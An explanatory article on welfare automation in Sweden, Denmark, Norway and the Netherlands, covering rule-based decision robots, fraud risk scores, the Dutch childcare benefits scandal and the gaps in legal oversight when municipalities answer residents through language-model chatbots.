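# What Nordic and Dutch welfare automation teaches about overseeing language models in public services

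## What was automated in welfare, and how does a chatbot differ?

Welfare automation is the use of software for work that benefits officials used to do by hand: checking applications against the rules, calculating payments, choosing cases to investigate and, more recently, answering residents' questions. *Striking the Balance* (Enqvist, 2023) traces automated processes in Swedish administration back to at least the 1960s, and Sweden fully automated its general child allowance in 1979. Danish agencies bought their first data processing machines more than sixty years ago, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024).

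Some later systems did serious harm, above all in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when the tax office wrongly reclaimed money from tens of thousands of parents. Municipalities in the region now also use chatbots and telephone bots for contact between residents and the welfare office. Some of these run on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and generates an answer word by word.

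### Who runs welfare

Parliaments write the rules, and national agencies pay most of the insurance-type benefits. People with no other income usually apply to their municipality for social assistance, a means-tested payment that Nordic Health and Welfare Statistics' *Financial social assistance or cash benefits* describes as often the last option in the system. The table below relies on Nordic Health and Welfare Statistics' *Organization of the Nordic social policies* for the other Nordic benefits and on borger.dk's *If you need help in English* for Denmark's central payment agency. The Dutch row draws on the OECD's *Labour market institutions in the Netherlands and Amsterdam* and the Asylum Information Database's *Social welfare*.

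| Country | Central bodies | Who handles social assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | UWV, the employee insurance agency: unemployment and incapacity benefits. Tax office: allowances for rent, health care and childcare. Social Security Bank: child benefit | Municipality |
| Denmark | Udbetaling Danmark: parental, family and housing benefits | Municipality |
| Sweden | Social Insurance Agency: sickness and parental benefits, child allowance | Municipality |
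| Norway | The state, through the National Insurance Scheme: unemployment and sickness benefits, pensions | Municipality |
| Finland | Kela, the social insurance institution | Kela for the basic amount |

Finland is the exception, having moved basic social assistance from the municipalities to Kela in 2017. *For Better and for Worse?* explains that Finland did this partly because people saw the municipal version as stigmatising.

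The countries also differ in how much they leave to officials' judgment. Sweden sets a national standard for living costs every year and deducts the household's income from it, so 200 kronor more in housing benefit means 200 kronor less in assistance. Norway has guideline amounts, but an official assesses what each applicant needs. The Swedish calculation is much easier to turn into software.

### Four kinds of system

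Maja, a fictional applicant, illustrates the differences. She is 34 and lives with her daughter in an invented Nordic municipality that uses every kind of system described here. Her temporary warehouse job has ended, she has 8,000 kroner in the bank, and she needs social assistance to pay the rent.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, mostly in the form "if this, then that", and does not learn from data. An automated decision is a binding decision about a person that software of any type makes without an official deciding the case. The Swedish child allowance is a simple example of both, because it pays a fixed amount for every child under 16 and leaves almost nothing to assess.

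Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, automated decisions on social assistance. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) follows an application through the process. The applicant logs in, enters details of their household, income and expenses, and books a meeting with a caseworker, who draws up a plan for finding work. A software robot then copies the form into the case system, fetches information about other benefits from a national platform, checks that the applicant has a plan and produces a decision. The applicant gets a text message and an email when the decision is ready. By the municipality's own figures, the robot handled 30% of digital applications entirely.

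Such a system gives the same output for the same input, so an error in the data can pass straight into the decision, as Enqvist points out. Suppose the benefits platform still lists a housing benefit that Maja lost in the spring. The robot subtracts that benefit from her assistance, and does the same to everyone else whose entry is outdated.

The Trelleborg robot handled 85% of applications at least partly. In more than half of applications, it collected information and did the sums while a caseworker remained involved. This is decision support, meaning software output that an official is meant to weigh before deciding. Maja's caseworker may have her note that the housing benefit has stopped next to a calculation that still includes it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the calculation despite the note. In a 2022 survey by Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, which the Nordic Council of Ministers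 summarises, Swedish authorities named the risk that case officers give automated decisions too much weight and lose the ability to question them.

Once Maja receives the money, she can be checked. Trelleborg normally picked every tenth application and asked for the documents, so everyone had the same chance of being checked. A risk score, by contrast, is a number, usually from a model trained on past cases, that ranks people for investigation. Enqvist reports that fraud detection is one of the main uses of machine learning in Swedish social insurance. Maja may score high because her irregular pay and recent move resemble those of people whom investigators caught earlier.

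Where fraud is rare, even a fairly good model can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 recipients have committed fraud and the model finds 30 of them. With a false positive rate of 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 who have done nothing wrong, so about three in four of the people flagged are innocent. For Maja, a flag can mean home visits, demands for bank statements and a delayed payment. She may never learn why she was flagged, and the municipality may not know either. In August 2026, the Danish parliamentary ombudsman asked Hillerød municipality whether it had insight into the criteria and patterns behind any profiling or control of this sort (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2026).

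Before any of this can happen, Maja has to find out that she can apply, and at that point she meets a conversational assistant, a chatbot or telephone bot that answers residents' questions. Odense's telephone robot, described in another letter from Folketingets Ombudsmand (2026), transfers callers to departments such as the one for cash benefit, the Danish form of social assistance, or texts them a link. The municipality expected about half of all calls to go on to staff. An assistant of this type decides nothing about Maja, but it can send her to the wrong office, leave out a deadline or tell her that she does not qualify.

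### How a chatbot finds its answer

Older chatbots choose from prewritten answers. An employee lists likely questions and writes a reply to each, and the software matches what the resident typed to an entry on the list. The project text quoted by Folketingets Ombudsmand (2026) describes Muni, a bot that 43 Danish municipalities share, as "FAQ-based". A bot like this can pick the wrong entry or find none, but a person wrote every sentence it can display, and a lawyer could read the whole list in an afternoon or two.

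Esbjerg's chatbot generates its replies from the content of the municipal website. The project description in Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Esbjerg Kommunes chatbot* (2026) credits it with understanding more than 90 languages and with writing better answers than predefined ones. Systems of this design generally combine a language model with retrieval, which means finding passages in a set of documents for the model to base its answer on:

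1. In advance, software copies the website and cuts it into short passages.
2. When a resident asks something, a search program selects the passages closest to the question in wording or meaning.
3. The program passes the question and the selected passages to the language model, with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model generates a reply word by word, each word a likely continuation of everything before it.

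None of these steps checks the finished reply against the law. According to Nordic Health and Welfare Statistics, a person with assets cannot receive cash benefit in Denmark, but the municipality can disregard assets worth less than 10,000 kroner per person. When Maja asks whether she can get help although she has some savings, the search step may return the passage with the main rule and miss the one with the exception. The model will then probably tell her no, in fluent, friendly prose. It can also receive both passages and leave out the exception when it summarises them. If she rephrases the question, she may get a different answer, and nobody at the municipality will have read either answer before she does.

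Retrieval makes a model less likely to answer from whatever its training text contained, including other countries' rules and old rates. A chatbot could also help people who struggle to apply because of language. Trelleborg gave instructions in Swedish, English and Arabic but accepted applications only in Swedish, so an assistant that explains the form in Somali or Ukrainian could help people complete applications they now can't.

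### The duties that recur

An authority remains bound by administrative law whatever software it uses. *Rettigheder i den digitale velfærdsstat* (2023), an analysis of digital welfare by the Danish human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, stresses that the Danish duties are technology-neutral and apply however an authority handles a case. The Swedish statute sets out such duties one by one and is available in English as the Government of Sweden's *The Administrative Procedure Act* (2017).

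An authority may only take measures that have a legal basis (section 5). Section 28 allows a decision to "be made automatically", but municipalities needed their own provision. The Nordic Council of Ministers notes that Trelleborg's robot was deciding cases before a 2022 amendment supplied one.

To hear the person, the authority must show them the material that matters for the decision and let them respond before it decides (section 25). Maja could then say that the housing benefit has stopped. To give reasons, the authority must state in the decision which provisions it applied and which circumstances settled the matter (section 32). If it wrote only "income too high", Maja would not know which income it meant.

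The duty of guidance requires an authority to help people understand their rights and how to use them. In Sweden, authorities must give people the assistance they need to look after their interests (section 6). The Danish rule is in section 7 of the Public Administration Act. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, says the rule is meant to keep people from losing a right through error, ignorance or misunderstanding, for instance by missing a deadline. The duty to keep records requires an authority to write down information it receives other than in a document if that information can matter for a decision, with the date and the name of whoever made the note (section 27 of the Swedish act).

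Norway's Public Administration Act has included duties to guide, investigate and give reasons, according to an older summary, Statsforvalteren's *Administrative law*. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires careful preparation and reasons. Most of the protections in the Swedish act apply when an authority processes a "matter", such as an application. Only sections 5 to 8, which include legality and assistance, also apply to an authority's other activities, and these would include a chat with a resident who has not yet applied.

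### Who can step in

An administrative court offers an individual the strongest remedy. In Sweden, the person affected has three weeks from learning of a decision to appeal, and the court reviews both its legality and its appropriateness, according to ACA-Europe. The court can correct Maja's decision or send it back. The Nordic Council of Ministers observes that the system that produced the decision normally stays unchanged, because the court has only the one case before it. In Denmark, independent appeal boards handle much of this review. The best known, Ankestyrelsen, also supervises the municipalities and can fine council members who break the law.

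An ombudsman can look beyond a single case but cannot change a decision. In Sweden and Denmark, the office can open an investigation without a complaint, and its criticism is influential but not binding. When the Swedish ombudsman found that the Migration Agency's software had rejected every complaint about slow handling, the agency partly changed its procedure. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman is now examining conversational assistants. *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing* (2026) lists the office's letters to six municipalities and a ministry, with questions about guidance, note-taking and impartiality.

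A data protection authority enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway. It can demand access to data and documentation, order a public body to change or stop its processing and, where national law allows, fine it. These powers apply directly to a risk score but less well to a chatbot, because a wrong general statement about the savings limit is not in itself a misuse of personal data.

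A court of audit examines how public bodies spend money and run their systems, and it can inspect software that nobody has complained about. Sweden's National Audit Office did so in 2020 and found that three agencies monitored their fully automated decisions only to a limited extent. An audit of this kind produces a public report with recommendations, so Maja would get nothing from it directly.

### The decision letter and the chat window

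If the robot refuses Maja, she receives a decision that gives reasons and tells her how to appeal, and a court can review it. However, Institut for Menneskerettigheder reports that the Danish municipal benefits system KY in some cases cut people's cash benefit without sending any decision. Even without a decision, people notice when their payment shrinks.

A wrong answer in the chat may go unnoticed. Maja reads that people with savings cannot get help, closes the window and borrows from her sister. She has not applied, so the municipality has no case to investigate and a court has no decision to review. The municipality may have a log of the conversation, but a log helps only if somebody reads it and spots the mistake, and Maja has no reason to ask for it. Folketingets Ombudsmand wants to know, among other things, whether Esbjerg stores its chatbot's output and who is responsible for wrong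 guidance.

Human staff make the same kind of error, but in one Danish case it was corrected on appeal. A municipal service desk turned away a person who wanted help applying for housing benefit, and Udbetaling Danmark later refused the benefit because the application came too late. Ankestyrelsen could overturn the refusal because the person had eventually applied and so had a decision to appeal.

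Nearly 400,000 Danes, 7% of the population, give up applying for benefits they are entitled to because they must apply digitally, according to a November 2025 survey cited in *Borgeren i den digitale velfærdsstat*, a brief from Magtudredningen 2.0, a Danish research programme on power in society. The survey covered digital services in general, not chatbots. A good assistant might well reduce the number and a bad one would increase it, but appeal statistics would show neither change, because people who never apply have no decision to appeal.

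## How did the Dutch childcare benefits system harm so many families?

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal received written decisions and could appeal against them, which most people misled by a chatbot cannot do, but for years this helped them very little. According to Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023), the tax office wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. In many cases it reclaimed tens of thousands of euros.

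### Payment first, checks later

The Dutch state covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. The benefits branch of the tax office pays an advance within eight weeks of receiving an application, before officials can check it. If a later check turns up a problem, the branch reclaims the money, usually long after the family has spent it.

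Lawmakers deliberately chose this design, which spares parents from covering the first months' nursery fees themselves. But it also leaves room for fraud, and an honest mistake can go unnoticed for a year or more.

On 21 April 2013 the television programme Brandpunt reported that a criminal group had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The benefits branch had been paying more attention to fraud since 2011, and the broadcast put it under heavy political pressure to do more.

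### A model finished in a weekend

The branch had already asked the consultancy Deloitte to help design a model for picking out risky applications. Four days after the broadcast, senior officials decided to speed up the work. Between 27 and 30 April, the weekend of the king's inauguration, the team developed the model further, tested it and put it into use. These dates come from Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the lower house of parliament's inquiry report.

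Nobody did an impact assessment. Deloitte assumed this was the branch's job, and the team leader in charge testified that such assessments did not exist at the time. Experienced staff chose the indicators, and nobody ran statistical tests beforehand to check whether the indicators predicted anything.

Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Each month the software added up the points for every application and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. One employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that they reviewed the top 100, but the branch had written that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.

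The director of the branch said the purpose was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face a large bill after the end of the year. The inquiry agreed that the original aim was to find errors, but said that in practice the branch confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud.

### Who the selection fell on

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The data protection authority could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013. Not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough on its own to make it high. Foreign nationals who live in the country lawfully can receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The authority concluded that the tax office could have used less intrusive data and that the indicator was discriminatory.

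Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. The authority found instead that the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. But the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which shows whether they received it at birth or after immigrating, so a Dutch citizen born abroad could still gain points for having immigrated.

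Staff also used nationality outside the model. From July 2013, those working on organised fraud requested monthly lists of applicants' nationalities to look for sudden increases. In two investigations, they asked for the details of all applicants with a particular nationality.

The inquiry reproduces the branch's own figures on its "high benefit, high risk" selection, a procedure that worked alongside the model and reinforced it:

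| Characteristic | Highest-ranked group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |

Poverty and single parenthood set the top group apart even more than nationality did. The responsible state secretary attributed this partly to the benefit paying the largest amounts to people with low incomes, but did not rule out bias.

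Retraining could make the imbalance worse. When officials mostly check single parents, most of the errors they find come from single parents. If these cases go back into the training data, the next scorecard gives single parenthood more weight. The inquiry found this feedback loop for single parenthood. It recommends combining risk selection with random checks, like Trelleborg's check of every tenth application, because random checks show how common errors are among everybody else.

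### From a flag to a debt

The official who received a flagged application could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax office confirmed in writing that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". The official therefore had no specific concern to check and could only search the file for something wrong. Experiments on automation bias test how well people do this.

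Meanwhile the branch could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents. Parents who asked what was missing or incorrect often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The faults officials found could be as small as a missing signature on the nursery contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution.

Under what the inquiry calls the all-or-nothing approach, a parent who fell slightly short on their own share of the childcare bill lost the whole benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nursery charges €15,000 a year. The benefit covers €12,000, and the parent owes the other €3,000 but pays only €2,700. A proportional correction would come to a few hundred euros. The tax office would reclaim the full €12,000, although the parent had spent all of it on childcare. Actual repayment demands sometimes exceeded €100,000.

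Parliament had left the law vague about the consequences of a fault, and the benefits branch read one article as leaving no discretion. The Council of State, which advises on bills, had urgently recommended a hardship clause for cases where the rules would hit someone unreasonably hard, but the legislature left it out.

Debt collection added to the harm. If the tax office classed a parent's conduct as intentional or grossly negligent, the law ruled out a personal payment plan. The monthly instalment was then often higher than the parent's monthly income, and the tax office seized wages and household goods.

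Objections changed little. The branch should have answered within six weeks but sometimes took as long as eighteen months. It often stopped the benefit in the meantime, so parents could no longer pay the nursery and might have to give up work to look after their children. It regularly decided objections without hearing the parents and did not reassess the case as a whole.

### Signals that nobody controlled

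A parent could also come under suspicion through the tax office's database of fraud signals, known as FSV. Between November 2013 and February 2020, it held signals and information requests about at least 244,273 people. The inquiry found that officials in the benefits branch did not routinely verify the fraud signals, yet the branch refused and stopped benefits because of them.

In 2025, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analysed this system in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. They used a method from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of people, rules and machines. The method maps who controls what, and using what information. They found three well-known types of safety problem.

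The first problem was that several divisions could enter and change risk signals in the same central database, each by its own standards. A caseworker who opened a record could not tell who had registered or changed a signal, or whether anyone had acted on it. The divisions' procedures diverged and the data got worse, which affected every later decision that relied on a signal.

They also found a runaway feedback loop around a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once somebody was on the list, risk models forwarded any new signal about them to a caseworker. Until 2019 the tax office also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, and during that time they were more likely than others to face another check and another mistaken finding of fraud.

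The simplest problem was a misunderstood tick box. Staff marked certain cases "1x1" to show that somebody still had to assess them. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been given the wrong explanation of the mark and took it as proof of fraud, so they denied the people in those cases a personal payment plan.

The paper is short, relies largely on a 2021 investigation by the consultancy PwC and does not estimate how many families each problem harmed. But it explains how people could suffer even if no official did anything obviously wrong. The person who ticked the box and the person who read it could both have believed they were following the rules. Someone who reviewed only the scoring model would have missed the tick box.

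### Courts that agreed with the tax office

When parents went to court, judges read the law the same way. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, approved the all-or-nothing approach and kept to it until October 2019.

The tax office made it harder for judges to see the consequences. It sent them incomplete files and regularly told them that parents would get a personal payment plan when those parents did not qualify for one. Even so, the district court in Rotterdam departed from the strict approach several times, but the Division overturned every such ruling. Judges from several district courts also raised the problem at an informal meeting, and the only response was another judgment that confirmed the strict approach without further explanation.

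Tweede Kamer concludes that the law had always left room for a milder reading. This is a strong argument, because the Division eventually changed course and was able to protect people under the same statute.

### The fall of the government and the inquiries

A first parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. According to the Dutch cabinet's later summary, the report's central finding was that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law in running the benefit. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021.

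The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the minister of finance €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file, using nationality in the model, and using it in the search for organised fraud. Computable reported that the tax office's systems still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality in May 2018. In April 2022, the authority imposed another fine of €3.7 million over the FSV database.

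The second inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), appeared in February 2024 and examined why this could happen. It faults all three branches of the state: cabinet and parliament for making bad laws and failing to repair them, the administration for acting unlawfully, and the courts for not protecting people although they knew of the distressing cases.

The committee criticizes its own parliament just as harshly. Members of parliament had pushed for tougher action against fraud, and journalists had encouraged them. The government also expected anti-fraud work to bring in revenue, which gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none. The committee warns that the same thing could happen again tomorrow.

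### Compensation in 2026

Almost six years after the government fell, the state is still settling claims. According to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a government progress report, officials have completed nearly all full assessments of parents' cases. Many parents are now claiming additional damages.

Parents can seek compensation for their losses in two ways. On MijnHerstel, an online portal, they list their losses and can expect an offer within about a month. At SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, they tell their story and the foundation works out an amount, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that it completes around 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of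 an offer for everyone by the end of 2027. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) describes an October bill that would set out the steps, deadlines and support more clearly.

The number of victims remains disputed. Bouwmeester's 26,000 is an estimate of parents whom the tax office wrongly labelled as fraudsters. The compensation scheme's figure is the number of parents whom the ministry has recognised as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC cited seven people close to the assessments, who said the ministry had recognised at least 20,000 parents by mistake and paid each of them €30,000 or more. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the ministry did not expressly deny the claim but said it could not give a reliable number without reassessing every file.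 It does not plan to reclaim the money. NRC also found that the mistaken payments had delayed help for actual victims.

Neither number includes the children. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim. Over eight years the state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother, and the family lost its home twice. The children had already received €6,000 to €8,000 each under a general scheme. According to *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026), the court called the case exceptional even within the scandal and did not extend its ruling to other children. The court has yet to decide how much of the harm came from the debts and how much from other problems in the family. A week later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked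 the state secretary parliamentary questions about the judgment.

Some children of affected parents also went into care. The government promised to review all their files but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

### How much was the model's doing?

Amnesty International's account centres on the model, which it describes as a black box that amounted to racial profiling, used by an agency that had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its own fraud detection. Amnesty nevertheless calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and lists harsh rules, rigid interpretation and ruthless debt collection among the other causes. Bouwmeester starts from the institutions and asks why parliament and the courts did not restrain the tax office. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, but they lead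 to different remedies. Banning or repairing such models is the remedy if the model was the main cause, but if the law was the main cause, people would have been ruined even with a perfect model.

Several facts suggest that the law and the institutions caused the harm. Bouwmeester dates the wrongful accusations from 2012, but the model only came into use at the end of April 2013. Parents could also be penalised through other routes. A separate team looked for organised fraud by investigating childcare providers, and one mother testified that the tax office punished all the parents who used the same provider.

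The number of reviews also supports this. If officials received 100 flagged applications a month from May 2013 to the end of 2018, they reviewed 6,800, about a quarter of the estimated number of victims. This calculation is rough because the rule about scores above 0.8 may have produced more cases, one parent could appear several times, and many reviews must have ended without a repayment.

Other agencies faced the same political mood and responded in different ways. Under a strict 2013 law on benefit fraud, the employee insurance agency UWV applied the rules rigidly, while the Social Security Bank and several municipalities found room for individual circumstances. The highest court for social security also took its first chance to test whether fines under that law were proportionate. Bouwmeester compares this with Norway, where a misapplied law was enough to lead the welfare agency to wrongly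 demand at least 2,400 repayments under national rules that broke European law.

Even so, it is hard to estimate an upper limit on the model's influence. The benefits branch shared risk scores throughout the tax office and with outside partners, so a parent's high score could affect investigations that the model had not started. Nobody can now trace how often this happened. The inquiry committee received scorecards and two training databases but not the results of the model runs, and it could not reconstruct how the model had worked. Discrimination is also wrong in itself, even when a parent who is checked does not have to repay anything.

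Most plausibly, the model helped determine which parents came under scrutiny, while the law and the way officials applied it determined what happened to them. Without the all-or-nothing approach, a flagged parent would usually have faced a delayed payment and a small correction. If the tax office had not used the model, it would still have demanded full repayment from any parent in whose file it found a fault, though probably from fewer single mothers and immigrants. Most of the financial ruin therefore resulted from law and practice, though the model contributed to its unequal distribution.

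### Suspicion, penalties and complaints

The tax office acted on suspicion without giving reasons and imposed penalties far out of proportion to the fault. Each failure made the other worse. Parents can supply a missing signature if they know about it, and can usually pay a €300 debt, but a parent who owes €12,000 for an unknown reason can neither correct the fault nor pay the debt.

No one who received complaints was both able and willing to stop the system, either. In a 2016 presentation, Deloitte noted that the branch was not retraining the model regularly and that staff did not understand the risk scores. In 2017 the national ombudsman called the branch's approach disproportionately harsh, but the ombudsman could only make recommendations. The highest court could have ended the all-or-nothing approach but for years chose not to.

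The data protection authority had the power to intervene but lacked information and, according to the inquiry, adequate resources. In April 2017 it received a tip about the tax office's use of nationality. The tax office replied in July that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of the benefits branch corrected this statement only in April 2019, when the authority's investigators visited the office. By then an employee had deleted the monthly nationality lists, citing privacy rules, and only one copy remained, in a colleague's files.

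The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its report on the childcare model in July 2020, more than three years after the tip. The branch had already removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, because it no longer helped to predict errors. More recently, the authority's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) assessed the tax office's plan for testing its selection instruments. Other Dutch bodies have also tried to make their risk scores fairer.

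## What went wrong when authorities automated fixed rules?

Software can do serious harm without learning anything from data. In 2019, 13 Swedish agencies made 121 million fully automated decisions, none of them with artificial intelligence, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). Although anyone with access to such a rule-based system can compare its conditions with the law, authorities in Norway, Sweden and Denmark ran faulty systems for more than a year before somebody made them check. Three problems recurred: developers translated the law into code incorrectly, the software skipped steps such as hearing the person's side, and a single fault affected thousands of cases.

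### Part of the law missing from the code

Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Vurderingsstyrelsens automatiske robotløsning førte til fejl* (2025), which concerns property tax, gives the clearest statement of what an authority must do before automating. The basic requirement is that a public IT system must support correct application of the law, including administrative law. Authorities can best ensure this by identifying the relevant rules early and building them into the system.

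An authority has to map the types of case the system will handle and the courses a case can take. Before automating a law, it should ask whether the law needs changing. Lawyers must be available during specification, design and testing. The authority also has to know where its data comes from and whether that data is good enough for a correct decision. It must test the system in the setting where it will run. How much analysis and testing the ombudsman expects depends on how much is automated, what is at stake for people and how much checking staff still do.

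The Danish property assessment agency used the robot, a program that imitated a caseworker's keystrokes, when compensating homeowners who had paid tax on excessive valuations. The program opened a property's file and looked for a compensation amount. If it found none, it closed the task, and otherwise it left the task to a person. For some properties, however, the compensation system had crossed out certain years because an old code for the property's use did not match its new legal category. The robot ignored those years and closed the tasks, although a caseworker could have removed the crossing-out by hand.

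The agency argued that the robot had followed its instructions exactly and that a caseworker with the same instructions would probably have made the same mistake. This may well be true, but it only moves the fault to the people who wrote the instructions. The ombudsman criticised the agency because neither its initial analysis nor its tests had revealed the problem. The agency gave one example of its testing in which staff check ten tasks that a new robot has completed and then part of a larger batch. A sample of that size can easily miss a rare combination of codes.

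Developers lose a law's exceptions more easily than any other part. They may not know about an exception, or they may replace a condition with something easier to measure, as Gothenburg did when its school placement software used straight-line distances. Sometimes the data lacks the information an exception depends on, as happened in Norway.

Norwegians who receive disability benefit may work, but their benefit falls if they earn more than a set limit. Some income is exempt, typically holiday pay from a job that has ended completely. Nav, the national labour and welfare administration, introduced automated reductions in 2014. Every month from April onwards, its software fetched the income employers had reported to a shared national scheme and compared it with the recipient's limit. The reports did not show whether a payment was exempt, so the software counted all reported income.

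In a hypothetical case, a woman can earn up to 60,000 kroner before her benefit is reduced. She earns 50,000 and receives 15,000 in holiday pay from a job she has left. The rules exclude the holiday pay, so she should keep her full benefit, but the software includes it, calculates her earnings as 65,000 and reduces her benefit for the rest of the year.

Nav's directorate knew about this. It told the Norwegian parliamentary ombudsman (Sivilombudet) that the income counted in the great majority of cases and that people in the remaining cases could report the error after the decision. In *Forhåndsvarsling ved automatiserte vedtak om reduksjon i uføretrygd* (2023), the ombudsman objected that Nav had accepted a system it knew would make some wrong decisions, and questioned whether the rule was suitable for full automation at all. The statement gives no figure for wrong reductions, and the software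 could not have produced one because it had no way to identify them.

### Decisions before anyone could object

Advance notice would have caught many of these errors, and Norwegian law requires it. Nav warned recipients when their projected income for the year was too high. But once their actual income had passed the limit, the software reduced the benefit without further notice, and they could only complain afterwards.

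In October 2022 a lawyer contacted the ombudsman about a recipient whose benefit Nav had reduced because of exempt income. Nav had reversed the reduction within three days of the complaint, but the software kept reducing other people's benefits for the same reason. The ombudsman therefore took up the general practice and asked for its legal basis.

The directorate admitted that nobody had assessed the legal consequences of skipping the notice in 2014. The developers had apparently assumed that a monthly reduction was not a formal decision, because Nav settled the final amount the following year. After looking into the matter, the directorate conceded that it lacked a sufficient legal basis.

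The directorate did have a practical argument for acting quickly. A reduction in May spreads the overpayment over the remaining months, whereas a delay makes later reductions larger or leaves the recipient with a debt the next year. Most recipients were therefore better off with a quick reduction. Sivilombudet sympathised but answered that convenience could not override the duty to notify, and that objections made in advance would probably mean fewer complaints later. The directorate had weakened its case by acknowledging that Nav depended entirely on recipients to say which income was exempt, which is a good reason to ask them before making a reduction.

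In January 2023 the directorate still wanted to keep the system and planned to seek a rule that would let it skip the notice. The Danish ombudsman also wants authorities to consider changing the law to suit automation, but before they start using a system, whereas Nav considered it eight years after it started using its own.

The Swedish employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, also left out the hearing, and some people lost their income because of a missing database entry. Jobseekers must report by the 14th of each month what they have done to find work. They could report online, on paper or in person. In certain programmes, someone who fails to report gets a warning, and after repeated failures the service suspends their benefit for a number of days.

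The software treated a report as missing unless it appeared in the reporting system by the deadline. Staff who received a paper form had to enter it twice, once in a document archive and once in the reporting system. If they forgot the second entry, the software notified the unit that handled sanctions. The unit could then provisionally withhold the benefit without anyone checking whether the form was in the archive.

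In September 2020 the Swedish parliamentary ombudsman (JO) criticised the service over a man in Norrköping who had handed in his forms on time. JO's *Kritik mot Arbetsförmedlingen för att myndigheten upprepade gånger meddelat en arbetssökande* describes how the service provisionally suspended his benefit twice in 2018 and dropped both cases once it found the forms. When the same thing happened again in January 2019, he received only a letter asking for his comments, because the service had stopped making automated provisional suspensions on 23 January.

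JO welcomed the change but did not consider it enough. A letter that threatens a sanction without grounds breaches the constitutional duty of objectivity, even if the jobseeker loses no money. The service later linked the two systems, so that scanning a form into the archive also registered it as received. A jobseeker could still get an unfounded threat if a caseworker was slow to scan the form, and JO suggested that an official check the automatic message before a letter goes out.

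The ombudsman had suggested this in a decision about the same fault published a few years earlier. One man who complained to JO learned on 26 March 2015 that the service had approved his February report. The next day he received a letter threatening him with a warning for not submitting it on time. In a case from 2016, a caseworker told the sanctions unit to disregard the automatic messages about a woman because the service had failed to inform her properly. This correction covered only the messages already sent. According to JO, the next missing report produced another message, and 16 days after the caseworker's call the unit provisionally suspended her for 45 days.

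### One fault, thousands of cases

The service blamed its problems largely on staff handling paper and oral reports, which 8% of jobseekers still used in March 2019. But the faults also affected people who reported online. *Sweden*, an article by Wills for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, reports that the service also blamed problems with its website.

Officials began to investigate when they noticed that the system was not producing some expected letters. Their review found that between 10% and 15% of its decisions were probably wrong, according to the public broadcaster SVT. The service reported 500,000 automated decisions on warnings and sanctions. If the error rate applies to all of them, between 50,000 and 75,000 were wrong. The article's headline refers to as many as 70,000 unemployed people whose payments stopped. That figure may be too high, because some decisions were only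 warnings and one person could receive several.

Wills writes that the service switched the system off in the autumn of 2018 but told the public nothing until SVT revealed the problem. The service gave the ombudsman a slightly different date, January 2019, for the end of automated provisional suspensions. The service promised to correct the cases of everyone wrongly affected "provided they are in contact with the Employment Service". People who assumed that the decision was right, or that they had forgotten to send the report, had no reason to get in touch.

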